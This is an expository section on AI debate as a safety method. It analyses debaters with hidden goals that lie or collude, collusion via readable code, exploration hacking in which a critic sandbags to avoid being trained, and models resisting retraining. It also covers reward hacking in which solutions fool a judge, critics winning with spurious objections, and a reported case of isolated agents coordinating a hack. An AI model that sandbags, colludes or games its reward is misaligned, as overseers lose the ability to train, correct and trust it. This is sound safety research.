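Every guarantee so far assumes particular goals for the AIs. Debaters want to win, reviewers want a high score, and an author who thinks the critic has some other goal is mistaken. We now consider the case where the critic really does have another goal.

Holland and colleagues write such an agent's payoff as its task reward plus λ times a latent objective, where λ measures how much the agent cares about that objective compared with the reward. The agents in the earlier sections all had λ = 0.

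### How much of another goal can honesty withstand?

Take the version of the first toy debate in which the judge catches a quarter of the lies that Bob doesn't challenge. Truth strictly dominated there. Now suppose that a false answer would lead the developer to install a software library that Alice favours, and that this is worth λ to her whenever the judge accepts the lie. Her payoffs are:

| | Bob inspects | Bob waves it through |
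|---|---|---|
| Alice answers truly | 1 | 1 |
| Alice answers falsely | −1 | 0.5 + 0.75λ |

The last entry reaches 1 when λ is 2/3. Below that, telling the truth is still Alice's dominant strategy. Above it, her other goal makes lying the better choice if Bob doesn't inspect, so she tells the truth only if she expects him to inspect.

If the critic misses some flaws, a large enough λ makes lying worthwhile even against a critic who always checks. In the author-and-critic game with planted errors, the critic catches 60% of lies, and the author loses 1.4 on average by lying. An author that values each surviving flaw at λ expects −1.4 + 0.4λ from lying, so it lies once λ is above 3.5. A critic that caught 90% of lies would raise this limit to 26. Raising the penalty for a caught lie from 3 to 9 would instead raise the limit to 12.5. Harsher penalties help here, unlike in the game without planted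 errors, because the critic checks no matter what the author does.

A developer doesn't know λ and can't isolate it by telling the author different catch rates, as in the earlier test. An author with λ = 1 would switch to honesty at a 40% catch rate, but so would an author that has no other goal and cares half as much about the penalty. An author that recognises the test could also behave as if λ were 0.

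### Choosing among true arguments

These thresholds exist because lying reduces Alice's reward. If her other goal doesn't require a lie, there is no threshold. When two truthful arguments would both win, even a λ of 0.001 determines which one she uses.

In an example from Holland and colleagues, a debater proves that a bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that points to neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about. The judge reaches the correct verdict but also forms a view about who is to blame.

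The formal result concerns a narrower kind of freedom, in doubly-efficient debate. Because the judge there accepts small errors in Alice's probability estimates, she can shift them slightly depending on some hidden fact and still win about as often as before. Each shifted estimate reveals almost nothing about that fact, but the information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds until the whole fact is revealed. Similarly, one toss can't distinguish a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from one that lands heads 49% of the time, but after 10,000 tosses they will have produced about 5,100 and 4,900 heads, and chance usually moves each count by only about 50.

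This proves that the freedom exists, but Holland and colleagues didn't test whether any trained model uses it. With the protocol's published constants, their theorem shows only very slight shading to be safe for Alice, so revealing much would probably take a debate of more than a million steps. Their measure also counts information that nobody intended to send, so extra information in a transcript isn't evidence of a hidden goal. For example, if a program searches a list for any faulty item and most of the faulty items are in the second half, the item it returns is a clue to where the others are.

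Rewarding Alice for accurate estimates may not stop the shading, since she can gain more from her other goal than from the reward. Holland and colleagues instead let Bob challenge a persistent lean. Honest errors fall on both sides of the truth, so they tend to cancel out over many rounds, while a persistent lean doesn't. By averaging over the last 100 rounds, Bob can expose a lean about a tenth as large as the error he could expose in a single round. In their theorem, an honest Alice still wins at least 60% of the time, and one with a detectable lean wins less than 1% of the time.

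To settle the new challenge, the judge has to recheck a whole run of rounds instead of one. The guarantee also covers only the steady lean that Holland and colleagues studied. It doesn't keep other information out of the transcript or affect which true facts a debater picks, and it holds only if Bob wants to make the challenge.

### Why collusion needs a shared goal

In a strictly zero-sum debate, the debaters can't both gain from colluding, because whatever a deal adds to one debater's reward, it takes from the other's. Equally matched debaters wouldn't gain by taking turns to win either, because each would average zero, just as they would in a fair series of debates.

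A goal outside the reward changes the sum. Suppose Bob favours the same library as Alice, and λ is 1 for both. With Alice's payoff first, the toy debate becomes:

| | Bob inspects | Bob waves it through |
|---|---|---|
| Alice answers truly | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Alice answers falsely | −1, 1 | 1.25, 0.25 |

The payoffs are no longer zero-sum, even though the rewards still are. If Alice lies and Bob keeps quiet, both do better than they would if she told the truth. But once Alice has lied, Bob gets 1 for exposing her and only 0.25 for keeping quiet. If Alice expects him to expose her, she tells the truth and the collusion fails. Bob prefers to keep quiet after she has lied only when λ is above 2.

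In a September 2026 post on how training removes unwanted behaviour, Brown, Kirch and colleagues take a similar view of debates in which a model argues against itself. They expect the incentive to collude to come mainly from similar goals, which copies of one model are likely to have. But the zero-sum reward pushes each copy to defect, so they think collusion will last only if the copies almost never do.

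### When agents can read each other's code

Bob's temptation protects honesty only if he can't commit in advance to keeping quiet. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied players who can commit by submitting programs. Each program reads the other player's program before choosing an action. An equilibrium between such programs is called a *program equilibrium*.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes Tennenholtz's solution, in which both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the opponent's program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. They then get 2 each. A player who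 submits any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching.

The players end up choosing a strictly dominated action. This is possible because dominance compares two actions while holding the opponent's action fixed, and here the opponent's action depends on the player's program, which it reads. Tennenholtz proved more generally that any play that gives each player at least what it could secure alone can be an equilibrium between programs, even in a game played only once (summarised in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*).

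In the toy debate with λ = 1, Alice can secure 1 and Bob can secure −1. The collusive outcome gives them 1.25 and 0.25, so programs can sustain it. Alice's program lies only if Bob's program is one that will keep quiet, and Bob's keeps quiet only if Alice's is the agreed one. If Bob submits a program that inspects, Alice's tells the truth and he gets −1. With λ = 0, readable code makes no difference. The payoffs then add up to zero, so neither player can get more than it could secure without giving the other less. For a goal that both debaters share equally, the results are:

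| λ | Neither can read the other's code | Both can |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Alice tells the truth | Alice tells the truth |
| Between 2/3 and 2 | Alice tells the truth, expecting Bob to inspect | Alice may lie while Bob keeps quiet |
| Above 2 | Alice lies, expecting Bob to keep quiet | Alice may lie while Bob keeps quiet |

A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will defect if the other player's code contains an extra space. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) therefore studies programs that run the opponent's program instead of comparing its text. These programs respond the same way to any two opponents that behave alike, so small differences between two models might not prevent a deal.

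Language models can't learn much by reading each other's weights, which are billions of numbers. But UK AISI points out that an AI may be able to make its commitments more credible by sharing part of its code or its written reasoning. For prover-estimator debate, Irving suggested letting Bob see Alice's reasoning so that he knows what she knows, but the same access could show him that she will lie only if she can count on his silence.

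### What makes two copies independent?

Two copies of one model may be able to coordinate without communicating. With λ = 1, Bob might reason that if models like him exposed lies, models like Alice would foresee it and tell the truth, leaving him with −1 instead of 0.25. So he keeps quiet, and Alice, reasoning the same way, expects him to. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) mentions that separate runs of one system could coordinate like this. Nobody has shown that debaters do so, but a proof that honesty is a dominant strategy doesn't exclude it, because the proof treats the other copy's choice as fixed.

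UK AISI's agenda asks what precise definition of independence these protocols need. At least four are possible, and isolated copies of one model meet some of them and not others:

| What "independent" might mean | Do two isolated copies have it? |
|---|---|
| Their random choices are unrelated | Yes, if they draw their random numbers separately |
| They can't exchange messages | Yes, for as long as the isolation holds |
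| They overlook different flaws | Mostly not, because they learned from the same training |
| They have different goals | Only if their goals come from their instructions |

Doubly-efficient debate relies on the first two to make its random draw fair. The second can fail in practice. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation group METR, found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the company Hugging Face.

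The fourth meaning matters most for collusion. If a model does whatever its prompt tells it to, two copies with identical weights have opposite goals when one is told to defend an answer and the other to attack it. Brown and colleagues consider this quite likely for models that follow instructions closely, but add that those models are less worrying to begin with. The danger is that the weights contain a goal that both copies keep whichever role they are given.

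A developer therefore has to trade off Bob's ability to keep up with Alice against his independence from her. If Bob is a copy of Alice, she is least likely to overpower him and he is most likely to know what she knows, but he is also most likely to share her goals and blind spots. A rival company's model of similar strength would be a more independent critic but less certain to know what Alice knows. Brown and colleagues point out that even models with different designs might work out that they have similar goals.

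### Refusing to explore

Training reinforces whatever earns more reward, regardless of λ. When Alice lies in the toy debate, Bob earns a reward of 1 if he exposes her and averages −0.5 if he keeps quiet. If he sometimes exposes her, training will make him do it more often, whatever he would prefer. But if he almost never does, his silence can persist, because training can only reinforce what a model tries.

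*Exploration hacking* is when an agent strategically changes what it tries during training in order to influence what it becomes. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* describes how a critic in a debate might do this by pointing out useful flaws with only a very low probability. Suppose 1,000 of its training debates contain a certain kind of flaw, and it exposes that flaw with a probability of 1 in 100,000 in each. The chance that it ever exposes the flaw, and so can be rewarded for doing so, is only about 1%.

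Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, give a formal definition with two conditions:

- On a significant share of training tasks, the model almost never produces the behaviour that the developer wants to reinforce.
- The model is nevertheless capable of it, since a similar prompt or a small change to its weights would bring the behaviour out.

Neither condition requires a strategy, so both can also fit the unlucky critic from the earlier game, which gave up checking too soon. Either way, the developer has a critic that could find flaws but doesn't look for them, and never learns to from its rewards.

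Jang and colleagues trained models to underperform on chosen tasks and found that some then resisted further training meant to restore their performance. The models were built to do this, so the result shows that resistance is possible, but not how often it would arise on its own.

Brown, Kirch and colleagues report early debate experiments in a companion post. They made models underperform on health questions and then trained them with debate-style rewards. The models recovered more slowly with weaker judges in one experiment and with longer debates in another. Collusion seems unlikely to explain the second result, because the debaters agreed with each other less on the health questions than on the rest. Instead, improvement on other topics seems to have stopped carrying over to health. When health questions made up half of the training, both groups of questions improved at the same rate.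 These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and Brown and colleagues caution that there may be a better explanation. Still, the behaviour lasted even though the debaters were bad at underperforming and the judge often penalised them for it, so a check that looks only for skilful deception would have missed the problem.

UK AISI lists a related open question. Most economic models treat a player's preferences as fixed, but a developer can change an AI's preferences in response to what it does. An AI that knows this may play the debate game partly to avoid being changed.

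#### What an exploration guarantee would have to show

Buhl and colleagues set out how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. The argument requires an *exploration guarantee*, which is evidence that the debaters aren't missing out on substantial reward by leaving good strategies untried. Without it, training might have settled only because the debaters stopped trying anything better, and theorems about optimal play wouldn't apply. Because the guarantee concerns only whether the model could score higher, the developer doesn't have to define scheming or read the model's intentions.

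One proposal for detecting a critic that loses on purpose is to compare it with a model that the developer trusts. Suppose the critic wins 40% of its debates. A weaker, trusted model writes 100 criticisms of each answer, and the best of them wins 55% of the time. The critic could then probably win at least 15 percentage points more of its debates than it does. But if the trusted model wins only 35%, the developer learns little, because there may be strong criticisms that the trusted model can't think of. The comparison is therefore least useful when the critic is far more capable than any model the developer trusts.

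Another idea is to freeze Alice and train Bob further against her. If her reward barely falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. But this assumes that Bob is trying to win. If he has the same hidden goal as Alice, he might avoid the attacks that would hurt her, and her reward would barely fall even if she were holding back.

As a countermeasure, Redwood Research proposes training the critic hard on flaws that people inserted or already know about. Like the planted errors in the author-and-critic game, this works only if the critic can't tell those flaws from other flaws.

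Buhl and colleagues say they don't know how to get a robust guarantee, and call this a major gap in their argument. In a forum version of the paper, UK AISI adds that it strongly expects a solution to need new techniques for looking inside the model. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the reward, because a debater that has explored everything will have found any persuasive falsehoods the judge favours.

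Even a perfect exploration guarantee would not prevent the problem in the bridge example. Jang and colleagues describe a form of exploration hacking in which a model earns nearly the highest possible reward while trying only the high-scoring behaviours it prefers. A debater that always wins with arguments that suit its other goal gives up no reward, so a test for missing reward would not detect it.

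## Do trained agents learn the honest strategy?

Buhl and colleagues built their safety argument around an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps twelve hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developer resets the datacentre. To argue that this is safe, the developer has to defend four claims:

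1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium of the debate game, so neither could do much better with any other policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent answers wrongly in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate doesn't drift much higher once the agent is in use.
4. At that error rate, the agent can't cause unacceptable harm.

The theorems about debate protocols are relevant to the second claim, and the fourth depends on how the company uses the agent. The first and third are about learning.

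To support the claim about reaching equilibrium, the developer must show that models of a realistic size can play well, that training has settled, and that it has settled on the right strategy. The second is fairly easy to check, because further training stops bringing much more reward, but the third is harder. Buhl and colleagues point out that algorithms can solve a leader-follower game quickly when all its payoffs fit in a table, but the payoffs of a game played in paragraphs of text don't. Training might also take very long to find the honest strategy if a model's knowledge is intuitive and hard to write out as an argument. Buhl and colleagues suspect that exploration hacking is the main way training would settle on the wrong strategy, but call this "mostly a hunch".

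One proposed remedy for drift is to keep training the agent while it works. The debaters argue about every answer, and the developer updates the model at regular intervals. If the training objective is perfect, the total extra harm compared with an aligned agent grows only with the square root of the number of answers, so a hundred times as many answers cause ten times the harm. Learning theorists call this a regret bound. The amount of harm also depends on how much damage one answer can do and how many answers the agent gives between updates.

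### What low regret guarantees

Regret is the difference between a learner's loss and the smallest loss it could have had. The usual version, *external regret*, compares the learner with the best single strategy in hindsight. If Alice lost 30 of 100 debates and would have lost 20 by always using the best single argument, her regret is 10. A *no-regret* learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

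*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) starts from the classic result that if both players in a zero-sum game have vanishing regret, their average play approaches a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, each player's choices average out to half heads and half tails, but the players may keep cycling between the two forever. A developer normally deploys the latest version of a model, not an average over everything it did in training.

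An equilibrium also needn't be honest. In the author-and-critic game without planted errors, if both players are no-regret learners, the author still ends up lying 25% of the time on average. In games that aren't zero-sum, such learners are generally guaranteed to reach only a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, which is a looser condition than a Nash equilibrium. In this game, though, the Nash equilibrium is the only coarse correlated equilibrium. With planted errors in 30% of outputs, the same learning would lead the critic to check nearly always and the author to lie almost never.

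Low regret directly limits lying when truth strictly dominates. In the toy debate where the judge catches a quarter of unchallenged lies, each lie earns Alice at least 0.5 less than the truth would. If her regret after 10,000 debates is 200, she has lied at most 400 times. There is no such limit when truth only weakly dominates, because if Bob never inspects, Alice can lie in all 10,000 debates and have no regret.

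#### When there are too many arguments to list

A debater choosing among all 1,000-bit arguments has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ options, and the standard learning methods keep a separate score for each. Storing those scores is a bigger problem than running enough debates. These methods can keep external regret to roughly the square root of T ln N, where T is the number of debates and N the number of possible arguments. Ignoring constants, about 70,000 debates reduce the average regret to 0.1 per debate, and about 7 million reduce it to 0.01.

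To avoid the long list of scores, Chen and colleagues assume that each debater has an *oracle*, a subroutine that finds the best argument against everything the opponent has done so far. A capable language model might serve as one. But even an exact oracle isn't enough. Suppose Alice hides a flaw in one half of a proof each round, and Bob checks the half where she has hidden more flaws so far, choosing the first half when they are level. Alice can predict his choice, so she alternates halves, starting with the second, and he never catches her. If he had always checked the first half, he would have caught her half the time.

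The solution is to add random noise to the scores before picking the best one, so that the opponent can't predict the choice. With this kind of oracle, Chen and colleagues get low regret without a list of all the arguments. They also tried the idea on debates between copies of GPT-3.5 about 100 reading-comprehension questions. When they added noise to the judge's feedback and let the debaters vary their wording, the judge picked the right answer more often, although the improvement was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). They didn't train the models, so the experiment gives little evidence about where training would lead.

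*The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) adds an assumption that makes learning easier. It assumes that a small, unknown set of the possible arguments is good, and that each argument in this set earns more than any argument outside the set, whatever the opponent does. The paper's algorithm builds a list of candidates by repeatedly adding a best response. A best response is always a good argument, so the list never contains a bad one.

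This gives low *swap regret*, a stricter measure under which the learner also can't gain by a rule such as "whenever I used this argument, I should have used that one". If all players achieve it, their average play approaches a *correlated equilibrium*, which is a tighter prediction than a coarse correlated equilibrium. The bound grows quickly with the number of good arguments, r, but doesn't depend on the number of possible arguments. Ignoring constants again, reaching an average swap regret of 0.1 takes about 230,000 debates when there are 10 good arguments and about 460 million when there are 100.

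Buzaglo and colleagues suggest thinking of the good set as the grammatical or relevant sentences, which is plausible because nonsense rarely wins a debate. But a fluent lie is also grammatical and relevant. To conclude that the learners become honest, we would have to assume that honest arguments strictly dominate dishonest ones, which is the hard part to show.

### Old rewards slow down a chain of deletions

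If low regret eventually removes dominated strategies, it should also remove those that become dominated later, and so work through a chain of deletions without anybody reasoning about anybody else. It does, but it can take an extremely long time. Wu, Xu and Yao (2022), in *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination*, show this with a game in which two players each pick a number from 1 to K:

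- Player 1 earns its own number, unless it is more than one above Player 2's.
- Player 2 earns its own number, unless it is above Player 1's.
- A player who goes too high loses a large amount, c.

Player 1 should never pick 1, because 2 is always safe and earns more. Once Player 1 drops 1, Player 2 can safely drop it too. Then Player 1 can drop 2, and so on, until both pick K and earn the most either can. This takes 2K − 2 deletions.

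Wu and colleagues study a broad family of standard learning algorithms, which add up the past rewards of each option and favour the options with high totals. They prove that if c is at least 3K², there is at least a 25% chance that one of the players still gives the number K zero probability after 3^(K−2) rounds:

| Highest number, K | Deletions in the chain | Rounds that may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
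| 10 | 18 | 6,561 |
| 20 | 38 | About 390 million |
| 30 | 58 | About 23 trillion |

The players learn slowly because each option looks good for a long time before it becomes dominated. The author-and-critic game with planted errors illustrates one step. Suppose the critic takes 1,000 outputs to learn that checking is worthwhile. During that time, lying would have earned the author 1 point per output, or 1,000 in total. Afterwards, each lie loses 1.4 points on average, so an author that compares total scores needs about 714 more outputs before honesty looks better. This delay is proportional to the time already spent. It is manageable with only two rounds of deletion, but in a long chain it compounds because each round multiplies the time taken so far.

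In the mechanism with 100 ballots, reaching honesty took 101 rounds of deletion. If each round after the first lengthened the training by 20%, all 101 rounds would take about 80 million times as long as the first. The theorem covers only one family of games, so it doesn't prove that training would be this slow with the ballots. But it gives another reason to prefer short chains of deletion, which also require fewer layers of belief.

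Low swap regret doesn't help much either, because a player can have almost nothing to gain by changing its strategy and still be far from the equilibrium. Wu and colleagues calculate that, with K and c both equal to 10, the best algorithm they knew of would guarantee after 10¹³ rounds that no player could gain more than a billionth by deviating. Even then, the players might never have picked 10, and might be earning at most half of what they could.

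Their remedy is an algorithm that gives older rewards less weight. A reward from halfway through the run counts (½)^β as much as a new one, or a quarter as much when β is 2. When all the players use the algorithm, the number of rounds needed grows only polynomially, and the players' current choices settle, not just their averages. The guarantee still assumes that there are few enough options to try out, so it doesn't cover choosing among all possible arguments.

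It is hard to say how closely a language model resembles the slow learners. Reinforcement learning usually updates the model on recent debates and doesn't keep a running total for each argument. But earlier training still affects the weights, and a model may be slow to return to an option it has dropped, like the unlucky critic that gave up checking.

### Debaters who don't know what convinces the judge

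The work on regret studies debaters who play one fixed game repeatedly, but in training, debaters face new questions and have to find out what the judge accepts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models this learning problem. The debaters know which rules the judge might follow, but not which one the judge is using. In each round, they get a question, Alice proposes an answer, the debaters exchange arguments, and the judge announces a verdict. They are never told the true answer. The paper measures success by how many of Alice's proposed answers are wrong.

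Their simplest example has four possible judges. In a version with a story added, the question in every round is whether the same piece of code is sound. Alice gives an answer and backs it with either a test report or a line-by-line trace. Bob then replies in favour of "sound" or "faulty". One of Alice's two arguments is decisive, meaning it leads the judge to the truth whatever she answered and whatever Bob replies. If she uses the other argument, the judge gives the verdict Bob argued for. There are four possible judges because either answer could be true and either argument could be decisive.

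Alice wins a round if the verdict matches her answer:

| What Alice tries | Bob agrees with her | Bob disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, decisive argument | Alice wins | Alice wins |
| Right answer, other argument | Alice wins | Alice loses |
| Wrong answer, decisive argument | Alice loses | Alice loses |
| Wrong answer, other argument | Alice wins | Alice loses |

Suppose each debater chooses a strategy that minimises its losses in the worst case. An optimal strategy for Alice is to start with one of the four combinations at random, keep it for as long as it wins, and switch to an untried one when it loses. Bob's worst case is that Alice has the right answer and the decisive argument from the start, and he then loses all T rounds whatever he does. All of Bob's strategies therefore have the same worst case and count as optimal, including always agreeing with her.

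With an agreeable Bob, Alice has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the argument that isn't decisive. She then wins, never switches, and is wrong in every round. Lechner and colleagues conclude that she makes at least T/4 mistakes on average over T rounds. The actual average is about T/3, because she may also switch to that combination after losing with another. Over 1,000 rounds, she gives about 333 wrong answers on average but never loses more than one round, so a developer who looked only at her win rate would think that training had gone very well.

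If Bob always disagrees, Alice loses with every combination except the right answer with the decisive argument. She tries 1.5 losing combinations on average before finding it, so she makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however many rounds there are. (The exact figure is 1, since one of the three losing combinations has the right answer.)

Within a single round, agreeing is weakly dominated. In the table, disagreeing is never worse for Bob, and it is better in two of the four rows. Comparing only worst cases doesn't rule out agreeing, though, because the two replies tie in the worst row.

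#### Measuring Bob by his regret

Lechner and colleagues propose judging Bob by his regret instead. This counts all his losses except those in *irrefutable* rounds, where Alice has the right answer and an argument that no reply can overturn. By this measure, a Bob who always disagrees has no regret, while an agreeable one has a lot.

This also gives a general bound: the number of mistakes is at most Alice's regret plus Bob's, because Alice makes no mistakes in irrefutable rounds and exactly one debater loses in every other round.

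It is less clear how a developer could use this as a reward, because they would have to know that Alice's answer was right to know that a round was irrefutable. Ordinary training may not need the correction. It rewards Bob for winning on average, not in the worst case, and he can't affect whether Alice's argument is irrefutable once she has made it. As long as she sometimes uses arguments that he could refute, and he sometimes tries disagreeing, his reward will favour disagreement. The example applies more directly to a Bob who rarely meets a refutable argument and so seldom has a reason to practise, like the idle Bob of the first toy debate.

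#### Opponents against partners

Even when performance is measured by regret, opposed debaters can do badly where cooperating ones do well. In another example from Lechner and colleagues, one special question has an unknown answer, which the judge's verdict always reveals. Everybody knows the answers to the many ordinary questions, but on each one Alice has to guess which of two arguments the judge will accept. If she guesses wrong, Bob can get the verdict overturned.

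Two debaters who want to answer correctly make at most one mistake, because they learn the special answer from its first verdict and already know the others. When the debaters are opposed, Alice loses at least half of the ordinary rounds in the worst case, so her best possible worst-case regret is T/2. A strategy that also flips a coin each time the special question comes up has the same worst-case regret, so it counts as optimal. If Alice uses that strategy and the special question comes up in every round, she makes T/2 mistakes on average.

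This argument for cooperation is weaker than it seems. An opposed Alice could remember the special answer, and her worst case would be no higher. The criterion permits the careless strategy but doesn't require it, and a learner that responds to its rewards would soon stop flipping the coin. Cooperation also assumes what debate is supposed to achieve. Lechner and colleagues define the partners' shared goal as making few mistakes, but nobody in training sees the mistakes, so a developer can't reward the pair for avoiding them. If the developer rewarded both debaters for agreeing with the verdict, both would benefit from verdicts that are easy to predict.

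#### The price of a wrong verdict

So far the judge has always followed its rule. Lechner and colleagues also find that if k verdicts are wrong, the damage can be much greater than k.

Suppose there are 100 arguments that might show the code to be faulty. If it is faulty, exactly one of them convinces the judge, and if it is sound, none does. The two debaters cooperate, and each can put forward one argument per round. With a reliable judge, they try all 100 in 50 rounds. They guess "faulty" in half of those rounds and "sound" in the other half, so they make 25 mistakes, and after that they know the answer.

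Now suppose the judge wrongly rejects the convincing argument the first 10 times it hears it. A single failure no longer rules an argument out, so the debaters have to try each one 11 times. The proof by Lechner and colleagues implies that any strategy then makes about 250 mistakes on average in the first 1,000 rounds, so about 25% of the answers are wrong even though at most 1% of the verdicts are. In general, if the debaters can limit themselves to d mistakes with a reliable judge, k wrong verdicts can raise the number to roughly k times d. For a learner who sees the true answer after each guess, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes, plus a term that grows more slowly.

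These are worst cases, in which an adversary chooses which verdicts to corrupt. Random errors usually do less harm, but they can also prevent learning if they are common enough. In one example, cooperating debaters make fewer than 9 mistakes on average with a reliable judge, but if a third of the verdicts are wrong at random, the verdicts carry no information and half of all answers are wrong. Training may bring real errors closer to the worst case, because it rewards debaters for exploiting any weakness in the judge that helps them win.

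### An attempt to train prover-estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on prover-estimator debate, in which Alice splits a claim into sub-claims and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true. Their main experiment used two copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model. The debates were about multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, which test understanding of passages that are often several thousand words long. When a debate reached a simple enough sub-claim, a much stronger model (GPT-5 mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash) ruled on it several times, and the majority ruling was final.

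Training ran for at most 100 iterations, with three debates per question:

- Bob learned in every iteration. For each sub-claim, the penalty was the squared difference between his probability and the stronger model's verdict of 0 or 1.
- Alice learned in every fifth iteration, by reinforcement learning. She earned reward for exposing sub-claims on which Bob was wrong, and for splits that led to a correct final answer. A further penalty discouraged her from moving far from the original model.

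Neither Alice nor Bob clearly improved. Bob's accuracy fluctuated around 60% with no upward trend, and his penalties varied widely throughout. Alice's average reward stayed mostly negative. Her policy barely changed from the starting model, so Guan and Hou think she would have behaved much the same with her weights frozen. In a sample debate from a model with three billion parameters, her sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and Bob gave nearly all of them a probability of about 50%.

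They also trained models with three and eight billion parameters. The largest took four days to complete 120 iterations. Bob's penalties still fluctuated heavily, and Alice's reward stayed close to zero.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn, but their results don't establish this. Alice was updated only every fifth iteration, at most about 20 times in the main experiment. The model had barely changed by then, so we can't tell where the incentives would eventually have led it. Guan and Hou list the small models, the shallow debates and the lack of any test for obfuscated arguments as limitations, and they say that the results don't refute the protocol.

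The rewards also differ from those in the theory. In the published protocol, Bob's payoff is the negative of Alice's, and a judge rules only on the last sub-claim. Guan and Hou gave Bob a separate penalty based on the stronger model's verdicts on his sub-claims. This should have made his task easier, because it supplied labels that the protocol is designed to do without. The order of play was closer to the theory, since Alice changed slowly and Bob adapted between her changes, as in a Stackelberg game.

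The experiment does show that proving agents have an incentive to be honest doesn't give them the skills the proof assumes. Alice has to be able to produce coherent splits before her choice among them can matter, and Bob needs some idea of what is true before Alice can benefit from his errors. Guan and Hou suggest first checking the final verdicts for noise, then training Bob alone until his probabilities are reliable, and only then training the two together.

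### Training that did change the models

Simpler forms of debate have given better results. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to debate copies of themselves, again on questions about long texts. AI judges answered more accurately when the debaters had been trained to win. Training didn't improve accuracy in *consultancy*, where a single model tries to persuade the judge unopposed. This suggests that having an opponent matters, not just practice at persuasion.

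But the debaters in that experiment were assigned their sides and had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so they couldn't learn to prefer the right one. The experiment tested whether training makes debates more useful to a judge, not whether it makes a debater answer honestly.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested something closer to that. At Google DeepMind, they trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. The same model wrote solutions as Alice and criticised them as Bob. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether Alice's final answer was right. It voted eight times on each debate, and each player's reward was their share of the votes, so six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The correct answers were not shown to the judge or used in training, but Kenton and colleagues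 could use them to measure what was happening.

They compared this with training the same model without a critic, and with training on the correct answers themselves:

| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads Alice's solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the performance gap between rewarding the model with the judge alone and rewarding it based on the correct answers. Even with perfect rewards, the model failed to solve more than a fifth of the problems, so most of the remaining errors probably reflect limits in its ability rather than a preference for wrong answers.

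The more important difference came after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge's verdicts kept tracking the correct answers for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters because a developer who can't check the answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

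It also matters for the claim about drift, because continued training can make a deployed agent worse if the judge has exploitable weaknesses. Debate delayed this problem in the experiment, but nobody has yet shown that the delay would last for a whole deployment, or that it would occur on work where answers are harder to define than in mathematics.

Further tests were also encouraging. With an even weaker judge, Alice learned to exploit it sooner, but letting her reply to Bob's criticism made up for this. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found no benefit from rebuttals when they ran debates without training any of the models, so the extra turn may be useful mainly while the models are learning. Kenton and colleagues also prompted the model to behave in misaligned ways, and training still raised its accuracy, with a larger gain under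 debate. But a prompt is much easier to override than a goal in the weights, so this doesn't settle what would happen with a model that resists training.

#### What the critic learned

The result depended on keeping Bob's criticisms short. In early runs without a word limit, they grew much longer, and the judge, which favoured longer texts, sided with Bob on almost every problem. Alice then lost whether she was right or wrong, so she had little incentive to answer correctly. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to exploiting the judge unless the developer restricts the players and tunes the game carefully.

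Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, in which the model's solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They attribute the difference partly to the problems, which were easy enough that the model could already solve and judge most of them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) likewise calls debate training promising but lists exploitation of the judge as an open problem.

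This is hard to avoid because Bob is rewarded for votes against Alice, even when her answer is right. The protocol relies on Bob finding real errors, but at the peak about three quarters of Alice's answers were right. In those debates there were no real errors to find, and Bob could earn a reward only if the judge made a mistake. Kenton and colleagues tried a prompt that told him to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws, but he was still rewarded for votes against Alice.

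The training pushed Alice towards correct answers and Bob towards whatever would discredit them, and both were the same network. A user who asks that network for a solution gets the behaviour trained into Alice, but one who asks it to review somebody else's correct solution may get Bob's false objections. Word limits make those objections less effective, but they also leave less room to explain a subtle flaw that is real. Kenton and colleagues want to find ways of balancing the game without this drawback.

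## How well do debate and critique work with present models and fallible judges?

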